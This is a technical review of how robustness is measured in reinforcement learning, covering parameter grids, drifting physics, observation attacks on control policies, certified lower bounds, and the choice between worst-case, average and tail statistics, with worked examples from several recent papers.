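Testing one parameter at a time takes far fewer runs than testing a mesh of parameter combinations, but it can hide large differences between methods. When only the ant's torso mass varied, Tanabe and colleagues found worst-case scores of 3,840 for M2TD3 and 3,510 for domain randomisation. When the mass of the front left leg also varied, M2TD3 scored 4,130 and domain randomisation 1,640. When the mass of the front right leg varied as well, M2TD3 fell to 100 and domain randomisation to −320. They trained new policies for each set of parameters, so the lower scores reflect harder training as well as a harder test.

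Adding a parameter can coincide with a change in the ranges of the others. For the humanoid, the mass of the right foot goes up to 8.0 in the two-parameter set but only to 5.0 in the three-parameter set. Comparing the two sets therefore mixes the effect of adding a parameter with the effect of narrowing a range.

Zhang and colleagues tried a joint test that takes less computation, in which they shifted all four parameters of a task together. They varied a single intensity from 0, the training environment, to 1, the largest allowed shifts. Their method, Adv-USR, had the best Robust-AUC on all three tasks, but its leads were small. On the task of swinging up a pole, it scored 881, compared with 867 for ordinary training. When only the pole's mass changed, the scores were 193 and 155, respectively.

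On the swing-up task, ordinary training scored between 137 and 784 when one parameter changed and 867 when all four did. This does not fit the paper's claim that all methods become less robust when the parameters shift together, although the claim is true of the walking robot's standing task. The changes may partly cancel out, or the intensity scale may include many mild settings. Either way, a joint test is not necessarily harder than a test that changes one parameter.

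This kind of test also covers few combinations of parameter values. Four parameters, each at its lowest or highest value, have 16 extreme combinations, and a test that follows a single line of increasing intensity reaches only one of them. For example, the test might include a long, heavy pole with strong damping but never a long, light pole with weak damping.

### Parameters that drift during an episode

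The tests so far hold each parameter constant for a whole episode. That suits a robot that picks up a load before setting off, but not one whose joints wear or heat up as it moves. Much of the theory instead lets an adversary choose new physics at every step, regardless of its earlier choices, so a pole could be short at one step and long at the next.

Preparing for such jumps can lower performance if they never happen. Tanabe and colleagues compared a version of their method with M3DDPG, which is built on the same basic algorithm but assumes that the physics can change at every step. In a test on the cheetah with friction held constant within each episode, their version had a worst-case score of 2,240, while M3DDPG scored −130.

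In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) rescaled each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1 and limited how far the parameters could move per step. In their main test, a trained adversary could move them by at most 0.001 per step, so crossing a full range took an entire episode of 1,000 steps. They also tried scripted patterns, including random changes of up to 0.1 per step and a steady drift towards one corner of the set of allowed values.

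Changing from fixed to drifting parameters reversed the ranking of domain randomisation and M2TD3. On a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, domain randomisation had an average worst-case score of 0.52 with fixed parameters and 1.47 against the drifting adversary.

It would be easy to conclude that domain randomisation handles drift better than M2TD3 does. The raw returns on the ant suggest another explanation:

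| Method | Lowest return, fixed parameters | Mean return, fixed parameters | Return against drifting adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 20 | 7,501 | 7,247 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 5,577 | 5,622 |

Against the drifting adversary, both methods earned close to the mean return they had earned with fixed parameters. The adversary probably moved too slowly to reach the worst physics in time to do much damage. The ranking may therefore have reversed less because of drift than because the test replaced the lowest return with something close to the mean, on which domain randomisation was already ahead. This is easy to overlook because both tests are called "worst-case".

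In the drifting test by Zhang and colleagues, each parameter of the four-legged walking task started at its nominal value and moved randomly up or down at every time step, with no adversary involved. The best method under drift was a simple penalty on the weights of the network that estimates future reward. With fixed parameters, this method had ranked third of six on average, and Adv-USR had ranked first. Under drift, Adv-USR was among the top two for three of the four parameters.

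They attribute the change to a drifting parameter reaching extreme values less often, which favours less cautious methods. The step sizes they list cast some doubt on this. Friction moves by about 0.5 per step within a range 4.4 wide. The typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it would equal the width of the range after about 80 steps. Some rule has to keep the friction within its limits, and a rule that stops it at the limit would often produce extreme values.

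The steps are also unrealistically large. The robot's shin starts at a length of 0.25 and typically changes by 0.1 per step. In a drift test, the evaluator has to set and justify both a range for the parameter and a limit on how fast it changes.

### Disturbances in training

In RRLS, domain randomisation and M2TD3 train on environments from the same set that the test mesh covers. To test their policies under unfamiliar conditions, an evaluator would need to add settings outside that set.

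RRLS trains TD3, its ordinary method, only at the reference values. On the hopper, that means a torso mass of 3.53, while the heaviest torso in the test is 3.0. The other methods train on the lighter torsos used in the test, which puts TD3 at a disadvantage. Because RRLS normalises scores with TD3's set to zero, some of the apparent benefit of robust training on this task may come from training at the tested masses.

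There is no strong reason for the training and test ranges to match. A training range has to be narrow enough for the policy to learn, while a test range should reflect the conditions of use. Zhang and colleagues report that it was hard to choose a training range when they used domain randomisation on a walking robot. The policy failed to learn even in simulation when they varied the motor controller's settings widely, and it failed on the real robot when they varied them only slightly.

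### Justifying a range

The best justification for a range is evidence about the system that will run the policy. Zhang and colleagues come closest to providing this for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Their simulated robot has a mass of 12 kg and no sensor delay. For the real one, they list a mass of 10 to 14 kg, a delay of up to 40 milliseconds, and motor strength up to 20 per cent above or below the default. These ranges are far narrower than the hundredfold range of pole mass in their cart-pole tests.

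The table doesn't include the measurements behind these figures, but the ranges have some practical support, because the real robot walked better with policies trained by domain randomisation over them than with policies trained with Adv-USR at the nominal values alone. An evaluator could justify the ranges more strongly with repeated weighings, the manufacturer's tolerances or records of wear.

Purely simulated tasks have no hardware to measure, so an evaluator can instead widen the range until every policy fails and report performance across the whole range. Training a separate policy at the most extreme settings also helps determine whether the task is still possible there.

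The clearest sign that someone picked a range to suit a new method is that the range ends just before the method's return starts to fall, especially if the benchmark they used has a different range. Another sign is that only the new method trained on the test range. Tuning a method on the test settings gives it a similar advantage. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by increasing the strength of their penalties until performance in the nominal environment dropped, which requires no results from the disturbed environments.

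An odd range alone is weak evidence of bias, since researchers often copy ranges to keep their results comparable, as they did with the hopper's torso. Results on more than one range are more informative. Tanabe and colleagues included the two narrow friction ranges on which domain randomisation beat their own method, M2TD3, and called the result a limitation.

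## Testing a policy against an adversary

A grid of fixed test settings can miss the ones that hurt a policy's performance most, so many evaluators use an adversary to search for them. Some adversaries push the robot or change its physics, as in the RARL tests, but most recent work studies adversaries that give the policy false observations.

Like the lowest return on a grid, the return under attack is only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return. Suppose the strongest possible attack would cut a cart-pole policy's average return from 500 to 120, but the strongest attack an evaluator finds cuts it only to 300, so the evaluator reports 300. The attacker's strength is part of the metric, because a weaker attacker that cut the return only to 450 would have made the same policy look more robust.

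### What an attack budget has to specify

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) use a common definition of the budget in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the policy receives a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the adversary may shift each number by at most $\epsilon$. Following earlier papers, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.15 for the cheetah, 0.075 for the hopper and 0.05 for a two-legged walker.

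Other papers limit the combined shift, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same $\epsilon$ is then a much tighter limit. The cheetah's policy takes 17 numbers as input, so an adversary that may change each by $\epsilon$ can produce a combined shift of about $4.1\epsilon$.

The same budget can also do much more harm at some moments than at others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. Hiding almost everything from the agent may do little harm on open ground, but on the bridge it makes the task impossible for any policy.

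Schott and colleagues also trained cheetah policies against attacks of one constant size and tested them at many sizes. Each policy was most robust near the size it was trained on and less robust to much weaker or stronger attacks. A test at a single budget therefore favours methods trained at that budget. This limits Andam and colleagues' results, because their older methods train up to the same $\epsilon$ that the test uses. Testing at several budgets would show whether the advantage holds.

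Schott and colleagues propose limiting an attack by its effect instead of its size. Under their limit, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to recover a chosen share of the gap between the worst-case return and the undisturbed return. In their experiments, training with this share set to 0.6 gave the best results. The idea would be harder to use in a standard test because the achievable return under attack is unknown and has to come from a learned estimate, so two groups with different estimates would set different attack budgets.

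### Noise, gradients and learned attackers

The simplest disturbance is random noise within the budget. It costs almost nothing to produce, but it doesn't use any information about the policy.

A gradient-based attack does. The attacker chooses a measure of harm $L$, such as how far the policy's action moves from its usual choice, and calculates how $L$ changes with each number in the observation $o$. The single-step version then moves every number to the limit of the budget in the harmful direction:

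$$\tilde{o}=o+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o L)$$

The multi-step version takes several smaller steps, recalculates the direction each time and keeps the result within the budget. Both versions need access to the policy network's internals, or to a similar network on which to prepare the attack. They also work on one observation at a time, so they maximise a proxy for harm and may miss the errors that reduce the return most over a whole episode.

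A learned attacker can plan ahead. The evaluator trains it against the frozen policy, as in the RARL tests, but the attacker feeds the policy false observations instead of applying forces. It could learn, for example, to steer a robot into a posture that makes it fall two seconds later. This takes much more computation, because the evaluator has to train new attackers for every policy tested.

### How much random noise misses

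*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares random noise with gradient-based attacks on four agents of the Dreamer family. These agents work from camera images and learn a "world model" that predicts how a scene will change. The tests covered ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten balancing and movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

The attacks had five objectives. Value suppression lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward, policy entropy makes its choice of action more random, and policy divergence moves that choice away from the usual one. Latent drift disturbs the agent's internal summary of the scene, and dynamics consistency makes its predictions differ from its observations.

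The table shows results for two of the agents on the robot-arm tasks. Each score is an average over a range of attack budgets, and a score of 1 would mean success in every trial at every budget.

| Disturbance | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 |
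| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 |

Both agents look fairly robust under random noise, where Dreamer-InfoNCE does better than R2-Dreamer. R2-Dreamer does better under four of the five optimised attacks, though some of the gaps are small. *ARB4WM* includes random noise as one of six disturbances in each agent's overall average, which makes both agents look more robust than they are under attack.

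No single objective was the strongest everywhere. Across the 80 pairings of four agents with 20 tasks, value suppression did the most damage in 32, policy entropy in 28, policy divergence in 12, and the other two objectives in four each. Dynamics consistency, one of those two, still cut every agent's score on the control tasks to roughly half what it was under random noise.

The success of value suppression is a little surprising, because a trained Dreamer agent normally picks its actions without using its value estimate. The attack probably harms the policy by altering the internal summary of the image, which the policy and the value estimate share. An evaluator who attacked only the policy's output could easily have missed this weakness.

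Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied how often the adversary could act. On four control tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.44 when value suppression affected every image, 0.68 when it affected every second image and 0.89 when it affected every fourth. The last score is close to the agent's 0.91 with random noise on every image. An adversary's budget is therefore incomplete if it states the size of each change but not how often the adversary can act.

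### Testing with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, comparing eight training methods on three simulated robots. All eight methods add a penalty during training to make a policy less sensitive to small errors in its observations. The three new methods, whose names begin with "RaC", adjust the weight of the penalty automatically.

Andam and colleagues used three families of learned attack. Robust SARSA learns to estimate how good each action is for the policy under attack, and uses the estimate to choose harmful errors. SA-RL and PA-AD both train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. The success of these attacks depends heavily on their own training settings, so Andam and colleagues tried 776 combinations with three seeds each. This produced 2,328 attackers for each method tested on each robot, with 432 from Robust SARSA, 600 from SA-RL and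 1,296 from PA-AD. Earlier evaluations they cite used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

All the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained for two million steps, as long as the policies they attacked. The attacks on one method on one robot took about 1,382 hours of processor time, and the whole evaluation took about 33,168. The final score for each method is the lowest of its returns against the three families. Four of the eight methods show how much this matters on the cheetah:

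| Method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 | 4,802 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 | 3,728 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 | 4,028 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 | −89 |

Without an attack, RaC-Radial has the highest return of all eight methods. It has the second highest against Robust SARSA but ranks seventh on the lowest return. A paper that used only Robust SARSA would have reported that RaC-Radial beat the older Radial method by about 650 points, but RaC-Radial loses by 300 on the final score. On the walker, RaC-SA ranks first against Robust SARSA and fourth on the final score.

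The number of attackers is a poor guide to how strong a test is. PA-AD accounted for more than half of the attackers but produced the lowest return in only 3 of the 24 combinations of method and robot. Robust SARSA, which had the fewest attackers, produced the lowest return in 13, and SA-RL did in the other 8. Some margins were tiny, but the pattern suggests that using different kinds of attack matters more than training many attackers of one kind.

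The effect of the extra testing on earlier rankings is less clear, because Andam and colleagues trained all the policies themselves and don't compare the new scores with published ones. They also don't report results for the same policies with fewer attackers. A graph of the lowest return against the number of attackers would show whether all 2,328 were necessary and whether the score had stopped falling.

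Two other choices probably inflate the scores. For each method, Andam and colleagues trained several candidate policies and reported the one that did best under attack, so the table does not show typical results. They also averaged only the middle half of the episode returns, so a policy that failed completely in one episode out of five could show no loss.

### When each method faces its own adversary

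Methods such as RARL train a policy and an adversary together, and the same adversary can then be used to test the policy. Zouitine and colleagues did this in RRLS with RARL and NR-MDP, the version of Tessler and colleagues' method in which the adversary's action is mixed with the policy's. They ran each policy against its own adversary for ten episodes. NR-MDP had the higher return on four of the five robots. On the cheetah, it scored about 10,990 and RARL scored −74.

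Zouitine and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that NR-MDP is better, because the two adversaries can do different things. In their tests with fixed masses and friction, NR-MDP had a lower worst-case score than RARL on all five robots. The adversaries may also differ in skill. If one of them learned badly, the policy facing it gets a high score because its opponent is weak.

A fairer test would be to train new adversaries against both frozen policies, as Pinto and colleagues did, with the same powers, budget and training time. Running each policy against the other method's adversary would take less compute and at least show whether a high return came from a strong policy or a weak opponent.

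### A common library for attacks

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, try to remove some of these differences with shared software. Their library defines a common interface for policies, attacks, defences and metrics, so a user can replace any one without rewriting the rest. Their benchmark also fixes the attack budgets, seeds and number of episodes. It tests six trained agents under four attack conditions (three gradient-based attacks and no attack) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and no defence), for a total of 192 configurations and 115,200 test episodes.

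Even with all this fixed, the choice of attack changes how the agents rank. The library's score compares an agent's performance over all the budgets with its performance without an attack. On a spacecraft landing task, an agent trained with SAC scored 0.967 under the single-step attack, and one trained with DQN scored 0.793. Under the multi-step attack, the SAC agent scored 0.590 and the DQN agent 0.848.

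The comparison is also uneven because the library limits the shift in each number separately for agents with a fixed list of actions, such as DQN, but limits the combined shift for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. The lander's policy takes eight numbers as input, so at the same stated budget, DQN's adversary can make a combined shift 2.8 times as large as SAC's can.

The multi-step attack did less harm to DQN than the single-step one, which is also odd, since extra steps should help an attacker. The default settings may explain this. The multi-step attack takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. If it starts from the true observation, it reaches the limit for a number in that observation only when all ten steps push the number the same way. The single-step attack goes straight to the limit. Reporting only the multi-step result would have overstated DQN's robustness.

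High scores can also be misleading. Without a defence, the PPO agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 on the landing task, which would suggest that attacks improved its performance. Mohan and colleagues say this is not real robustness, because the agent had learned the task badly and small disturbances sometimes helped it. On a driving task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence in the results table. A policy that behaves almost the same whatever it observes would produce that result.

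The defences are filters that clean up an observation before the policy uses it. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score under the multi-step attack from 0.590 to 0.752. But the library's attacks can't adapt to the filter, because they have access only to the policy. In *ARB4WM*, image compression and median filtering recovered part of the performance lost to attacks that didn't account for them, but much less when the attacks did. The gain in RoAd-RL may also shrink against attacks that account for the filter.

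RoAd-RL therefore makes a given attack easier to repeat but does not make it stronger. It has no learned attackers like those of Andam and colleagues. Its developers leave certificates for future work, along with attacks that don't need access to the policy's network.

### Korkmaz's objection

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that the search for worst-case attacks has distracted researchers from ordinary changes that do as much damage. Korkmaz tested policies that play Atari games from images, comparing an optimised attack with simple changes that require no knowledge of the policy. These changes included blurring the image, shifting it by a pixel or two, rotating it slightly, and altering its brightness and contrast.

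In the game BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees cut the policy's score by 99.7 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for the optimised attack. In JamesBond, a change in brightness and contrast cut the score by 91 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the attack. Many of the simple changes were also less noticeable than the attack, according to a measure of how similar two images look to people.

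Korkmaz claims that training a policy against attacks can make it more fragile. The performance of a policy trained this way collapsed almost completely over a range of brightness changes, while an ordinary policy was hardly affected.

The best defense of adversarial training is that it is meant to protect a policy only from small changes to each pixel, within a set budget. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a bright one, which is a far larger change than a typical budget allows. A failure after such a shift therefore does not violate the guarantee the policy was trained for.

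The optimised attack also searches for the smallest change that makes the policy switch actions, not the change that reduces the score most, so it isn't a true worst case. The JamesBond result may therefore reflect a weak attack as well as a damaging change in brightness.

Korkmaz's own results also limit the claim about fragility. Blurring the image in BankHeist lowered the ordinary policy's score by 98.3 per cent, but lowered the score of a policy trained with SA-DDQN, a method for resisting attacks, by only 0.3 per cent. Most of the other changes in that comparison ruined all the policies, so they give little evidence either way. Which policy is more fragile seems to depend on the type and size of the change.

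The reply does not answer the main objection. A limit on the change to each pixel is easy to define, but it poorly describes how images from a real camera vary. A policy that scores well under attack still needs to be tested with blur, tilt and changes in lighting.

### Certified lower bounds

A certificate approaches the worst case from the other side. Instead of looking for a damaging attack, the evaluator proves that no attack within the budget can push the expected return below a certain value. For the same policy, budget and type of disturbance, this gives:

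$$\text{certified return}\;\le\;\text{true worst case}\;\le\;\text{lowest return under attack}$$

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) presents certificates as a way out of the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others find an attack that breaks it. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An early method, CARRL (2020), calculated guaranteed values for each action at each observation. Later methods bound the return of a whole episode.

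Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, describe a widely used approach called policy smoothing. The evaluator adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation and runs the policy many times without an attack. Let $p$ be a cautious estimate of the probability that its return is at least $C$. If an adversary then changes the observations, the probability of still reaching $C$ is at least

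$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The budget $\tau$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every step of the episode. Repeating the calculation for many values of $C$ gives a lower bound on the expected return. Since $p$ comes from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent.

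Suppose a noisy policy reaches a return of 400 with probability 0.9. If $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, the guaranteed probability is 0.61. It falls to 0.24 when $\tau$ is $2\sigma$ and to 0.04 when $\tau$ is $3\sigma$.

Papers seldom use certificates as their main score, partly because the certified return soon drops to zero as the adversary's budget grows. Wang and colleagues note this drop, and also that the certified return is far below what the same policy earns without noise. Adding more noise slows the drop but makes the task harder. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy policy, which may not be the one people want to use.

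The budgets in attack papers are well beyond what this method can usefully certify. On the cheetah, Andam and colleagues allow a change of 0.15 in each of 17 numbers at every step, which gives a $\tau$ of about 19.6 over 1,000 steps. To keep $\tau$ no larger than $\sigma$, the evaluator would have to add noise about 130 times as large as the largest change the adversary can make to any one number, and it is hard to imagine a policy that could still run with that much noise.

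A robust policy can have a low certificate if the proof is loose. Comparing certificates from different proof methods is therefore as risky as comparing returns under different attackers.

Researchers are raising the bounds by training policies for them directly. Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, achieved up to twice the certified return of earlier methods on tasks with a fixed list of actions. Li and colleagues found that policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary ones, especially at large budgets. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds because the policies became too cautious to earn much reward.

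## Worst-case, average and quantile scores

Whether the disturbances come from a mesh or an adversary, the evaluator ends up with a list of average returns and has to reduce it to one or two numbers. The choice of number can decide which policy wins. Suppose two policies for a walking robot have these average returns at five levels of friction, given as multiples of the nominal level:

| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
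|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Policy B | 550 | 600 | 650 | 600 | 550 |

### Six statistics for the same returns

Let $J_i$ be a policy's average return at setting $i$, $J_0$ its return at the nominal setting, and $w_i$ the weight of setting $i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The next table gives six statistics for the two policies, using equal weights and a tail fraction $\alpha$ of 0.5.

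| Statistic | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | $J_0$ | 1,000 | 650 |
| Minimum (worst-case score) | $\min_i J_i$ | 300 | 550 |
| Weighted mean (average-case score) | $\sum_i w_i J_i$ | 600 | 590 |
| Lower quantile | $q_\alpha=\min\{r:\sum_{i:\,J_i\le r}w_i\ge\alpha\}$ | 700 | 600 |
| Mean of the worst fraction (CVaR) | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}q_u\,du$ | 380 | 560 |
| Share of nominal return retained | $\min_i J_i\,/\,J_0$ | 0.30 | 0.85 |

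A does better on three of these and B on the other three. The means are so close that raising the weight of the two extreme friction levels from 20 to 22 per cent each, and lowering the others equally, would put B ahead.

The quantile and conditional value at risk (CVaR) give different results even with the same $\alpha$. The quantile at 0.5 is the median, which does not depend on how far returns fall below it. CVaR averages the worst half of the returns, so A's two returns of 300 lower it. Evaluators usually want a smaller $\alpha$, such as 0.1, but with only five equally weighted settings, both statistics would then equal the minimum.

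CVaR is closely related to the max-min objective. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest mean an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it can make bad outcomes up to ten times as likely, but it can make the worst one certain only if that outcome already had a probability of at least 0.1.

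The notation for the tail fraction varies between papers. In *Adversarial Diffusion*, a level of 0.9 would mean the worst 90 per cent of returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that defines CVaR for losses, it means the worst 10 per cent. Readers therefore need the definition to interpret scores such as the CVaR values at levels 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in *Fast and Robust* (2025).

The meaning of a tail score also depends on what the tail is taken over. *Fast and Robust* uses test tasks, while Zhang and colleagues take their quantile over the episodes at each setting. A low quantile over episodes reveals a policy that sometimes fails by bad luck, whereas one over settings reveals a policy that fails under particular physics.

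The share of nominal return retained is the easiest of the six to misread, because a policy can improve it by doing worse in the nominal environment. In the hopper results of *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a method called BAR had a return of 3,684 without an attack and 1,340 under the worst of six attacks. An older method, SA, had 3,518 and 1,286. BAR was ahead on both, but SA ranked higher on the share retained, with 36.6 per cent against BAR's 36.4 per cent. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the nominal return. It also changes if a constant is added to every return, and it makes no sense when the nominal return is zero or negative.

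Another option is to count the settings in which the policy's score reaches a threshold. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) calls this coverage and estimates it from 4,096 random settings, with a different threshold for each task. Coverage suits tasks with a natural pass mark, such as fitting a part into a slot. Without one, the choice of threshold can decide which policy ranks higher. In the friction example, B passes in all five settings and A in three with a threshold of 500, but with a threshold of 620, A passes in three and B in one.

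### Failures that an average hides

Each $J_i$ is an average over episodes, so even the minimum over settings can miss occasional failures. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) gives the example of two robots with the same average return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs the other 15 per cent, while the other always cooks a decent breakfast. The paper proposes a score that subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean, with users choosing the multiple according to how much they value consistency.

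They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of an episode's return from the median return. They chose it because a few odd episodes hardly affect it, but that makes it a poor fit for their example. More than half of the episodes there are superb breakfasts. If these all earn the same return, that return is the median and the spread is zero, as it is for the consistent robot, so the two robots still tie. The standard deviation or the mean of the worst 10 per cent of episodes would separate them.

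### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the best work on this question comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, where planners can't agree on how likely different futures are. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) divides the calculation of a robustness metric into three steps. The first step leaves each outcome as it is, converts it to regret (how far it falls short of the best available option in the same scenario) or marks it as a pass or fail. The second selects which scenarios to use, such as all of them or only the worst. The third combines the selected values, for example by taking their mean or spread.

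The minimum and the mean differ mainly in the second step, but changing the first step, for example to use regret, can matter as much. In the friction example, A's largest regret is 250, at the extremes, and B's is 350, at the nominal setting, so A ranks above B on regret but below it on the minimum. A drawback of regret as a standard is that it depends on which other policies are in the comparison. Adding a third policy with a return of 900 at both extremes and zero elsewhere would raise A's largest regret to 600 and leave B's at 350, putting B ahead.

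McPhail and colleagues compared metrics on three planning problems by counting how often each pair of metrics ranked two plans in the same order. The minimum and the mean agreed on 98 to 100 per cent of pairs of plans in a flood-protection problem, 90 to 95 per cent in the management of Lake Como in Italy, and only 41 per cent for Adelaide's water supply. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in the worst scenario, so the minimum ranked them as equal while the mean separated them.

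The same thing can happen with robots. If the evaluator widens the range until the robot falls immediately under every policy, the minimum score mostly reflects how long the robot takes to fall, which helps little in choosing between policies.

According to McPhail and colleagues, if one option beats another in every scenario, the two keep the same order under every metric. This is true of the minimum, mean, quantile and CVaR, but not of metrics that reward consistency. For example, if B's nominal return doubled to 1,300 and its other returns rose very slightly, B would do better than before in every scenario, but the share of its nominal return that it retained would fall from 0.85 to about 0.42.

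They advise choosing a metric by first considering the consequences of failure. Running out of water would be a disaster for a city, so its planners should look at the extreme scenarios. A stream restoration project can tolerate some bad outcomes, so a broader set of scenarios is more suitable. For policies, the minimum similarly fits cases where one failure would be unacceptable and every tested setting could occur. The mean fits a policy that will run many times under conditions whose frequencies are roughly known, so that good runs can make up for bad ones. CVaR lies between the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.

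Other papers, like that of Wu and colleagues, train for the worst case but report a mean. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses the same average over all parameter values as its "robustness metric", and Chen and colleagues start from the max-min objective but report average scores at each level of disturbance. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an exception because it scores each method by its worst result over all the test environments. It repeats this for three ranges of increasing width.

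### The RRLS results

The two-policy example has a real counterpart in RRLS, where Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five robots, using the three-parameter mesh and ten seeds per method. On their scale, ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3, which trains for the worst case, scores 1. The table gives scores averaged over the five robots. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation across seeds, also averaged over the robots.

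| Method | Worst-case score | Average-case score |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Ordinary training | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 leads on the worst case and domain randomisation on the average, as their training objectives would suggest. RARL beats ordinary training on the first measure and loses to it on the second. The spreads are large, though, and the raw returns of the two leading methods give a better idea of where the reversal is real:

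| Robot | M2TD3, lowest | Domain randomisation, lowest | M2TD3, mean | Domain randomisation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 ± 649 | 20 ± 395 | 5,577 ± 317 | 7,501 ± 143 |
| Cheetah | 2,032 ± 410 | 2,211 ± 916 | 4,001 ± 315 | 6,170 ± 443 |
| Hopper | 274 ± 132 | 245 ± 167 | 1,193 ± 255 | 1,688 ± 226 |
| Humanoid | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 109,598 ± 12,992 | 110,940 ± 22,396 |
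| Walker | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1,318 ± 778 | 4,311 ± 878 | 4,611 ± 463 |

Only the ant shows a clear reversal. On the cheetah, domain randomisation leads on both measures. M2TD3's worst-case leads on the hopper and the humanoid are small compared with the variation between seeds, and its lead on the walker is weak evidence at best. The humanoid also accounts for most of the spread in the summary table. M2TD3's lead over ordinary training on that robot is less than a third of its own standard deviation, but it equals a full point on the normalised scale.

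RARL's results are a good argument for reporting both worst-case and average returns. It had a higher worst-case return than ordinary training on all five robots. But its average return on the cheetah was 207, against 2,351 for ordinary training, and its average was also lower on the hopper and the walker. Like the rover that never approached its goal, the cheetah's policy loses little under disturbance partly because its return was already low. Zouitine and colleagues comment that robust methods can yield policies "that lack applicability in practice". They write that RARL had the better average only on the humanoid, but their table shows that it was also well ahead on the ant.

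A later method suggests that the two measures need not conflict. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* introduced IWOCS, which finds the worst setting for the current policy, trains an ordinary policy in that setting, adds it to a collection and repeats. The combined policy acts on the most pessimistic of the collection's estimates that apply to the current state. If none applies, it falls back on a policy trained with domain randomisation.

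On 11 versions of the tasks, IWOCS had an average worst-case score of 1.88, compared with 1.0 for M2TD3 and 0.7 for domain randomisation. Its average-case score was 3.01, compared with 0.45 for M2TD3 and 1.21 for domain randomisation. The worst-case lead comes almost entirely from two hopper tasks, where IWOCS scored 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its worst-case average would be about 1.08, roughly the same as M2TD3's. Its average-case lead would still be large, so on these tasks at least, a method could match M2TD3, the worst-case specialist, without giving up average performance.

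### Noise pulls the minimum down

A grid with five values for each of three parameters has 125 settings. Suppose a policy's true average return is 500 in every setting, but each measured average has a standard error of 50 because the evaluator ran only a few episodes. The lowest measured average would then have an expected value of about 370 because of noise alone, and an evaluator who used it as the worst-case score would report a weakness the policy doesn't have.

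In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, Van Hasselt (2013) proves that the highest of several noisy averages overestimates the highest true mean, unless noise never changes which option has the highest average. Reversing the signs shows that the lowest average underestimates the lowest true mean. The bias is largest when all the true means are equal, as in this example. He also explains that, for most kinds of data, no estimator can be unbiased in every case.

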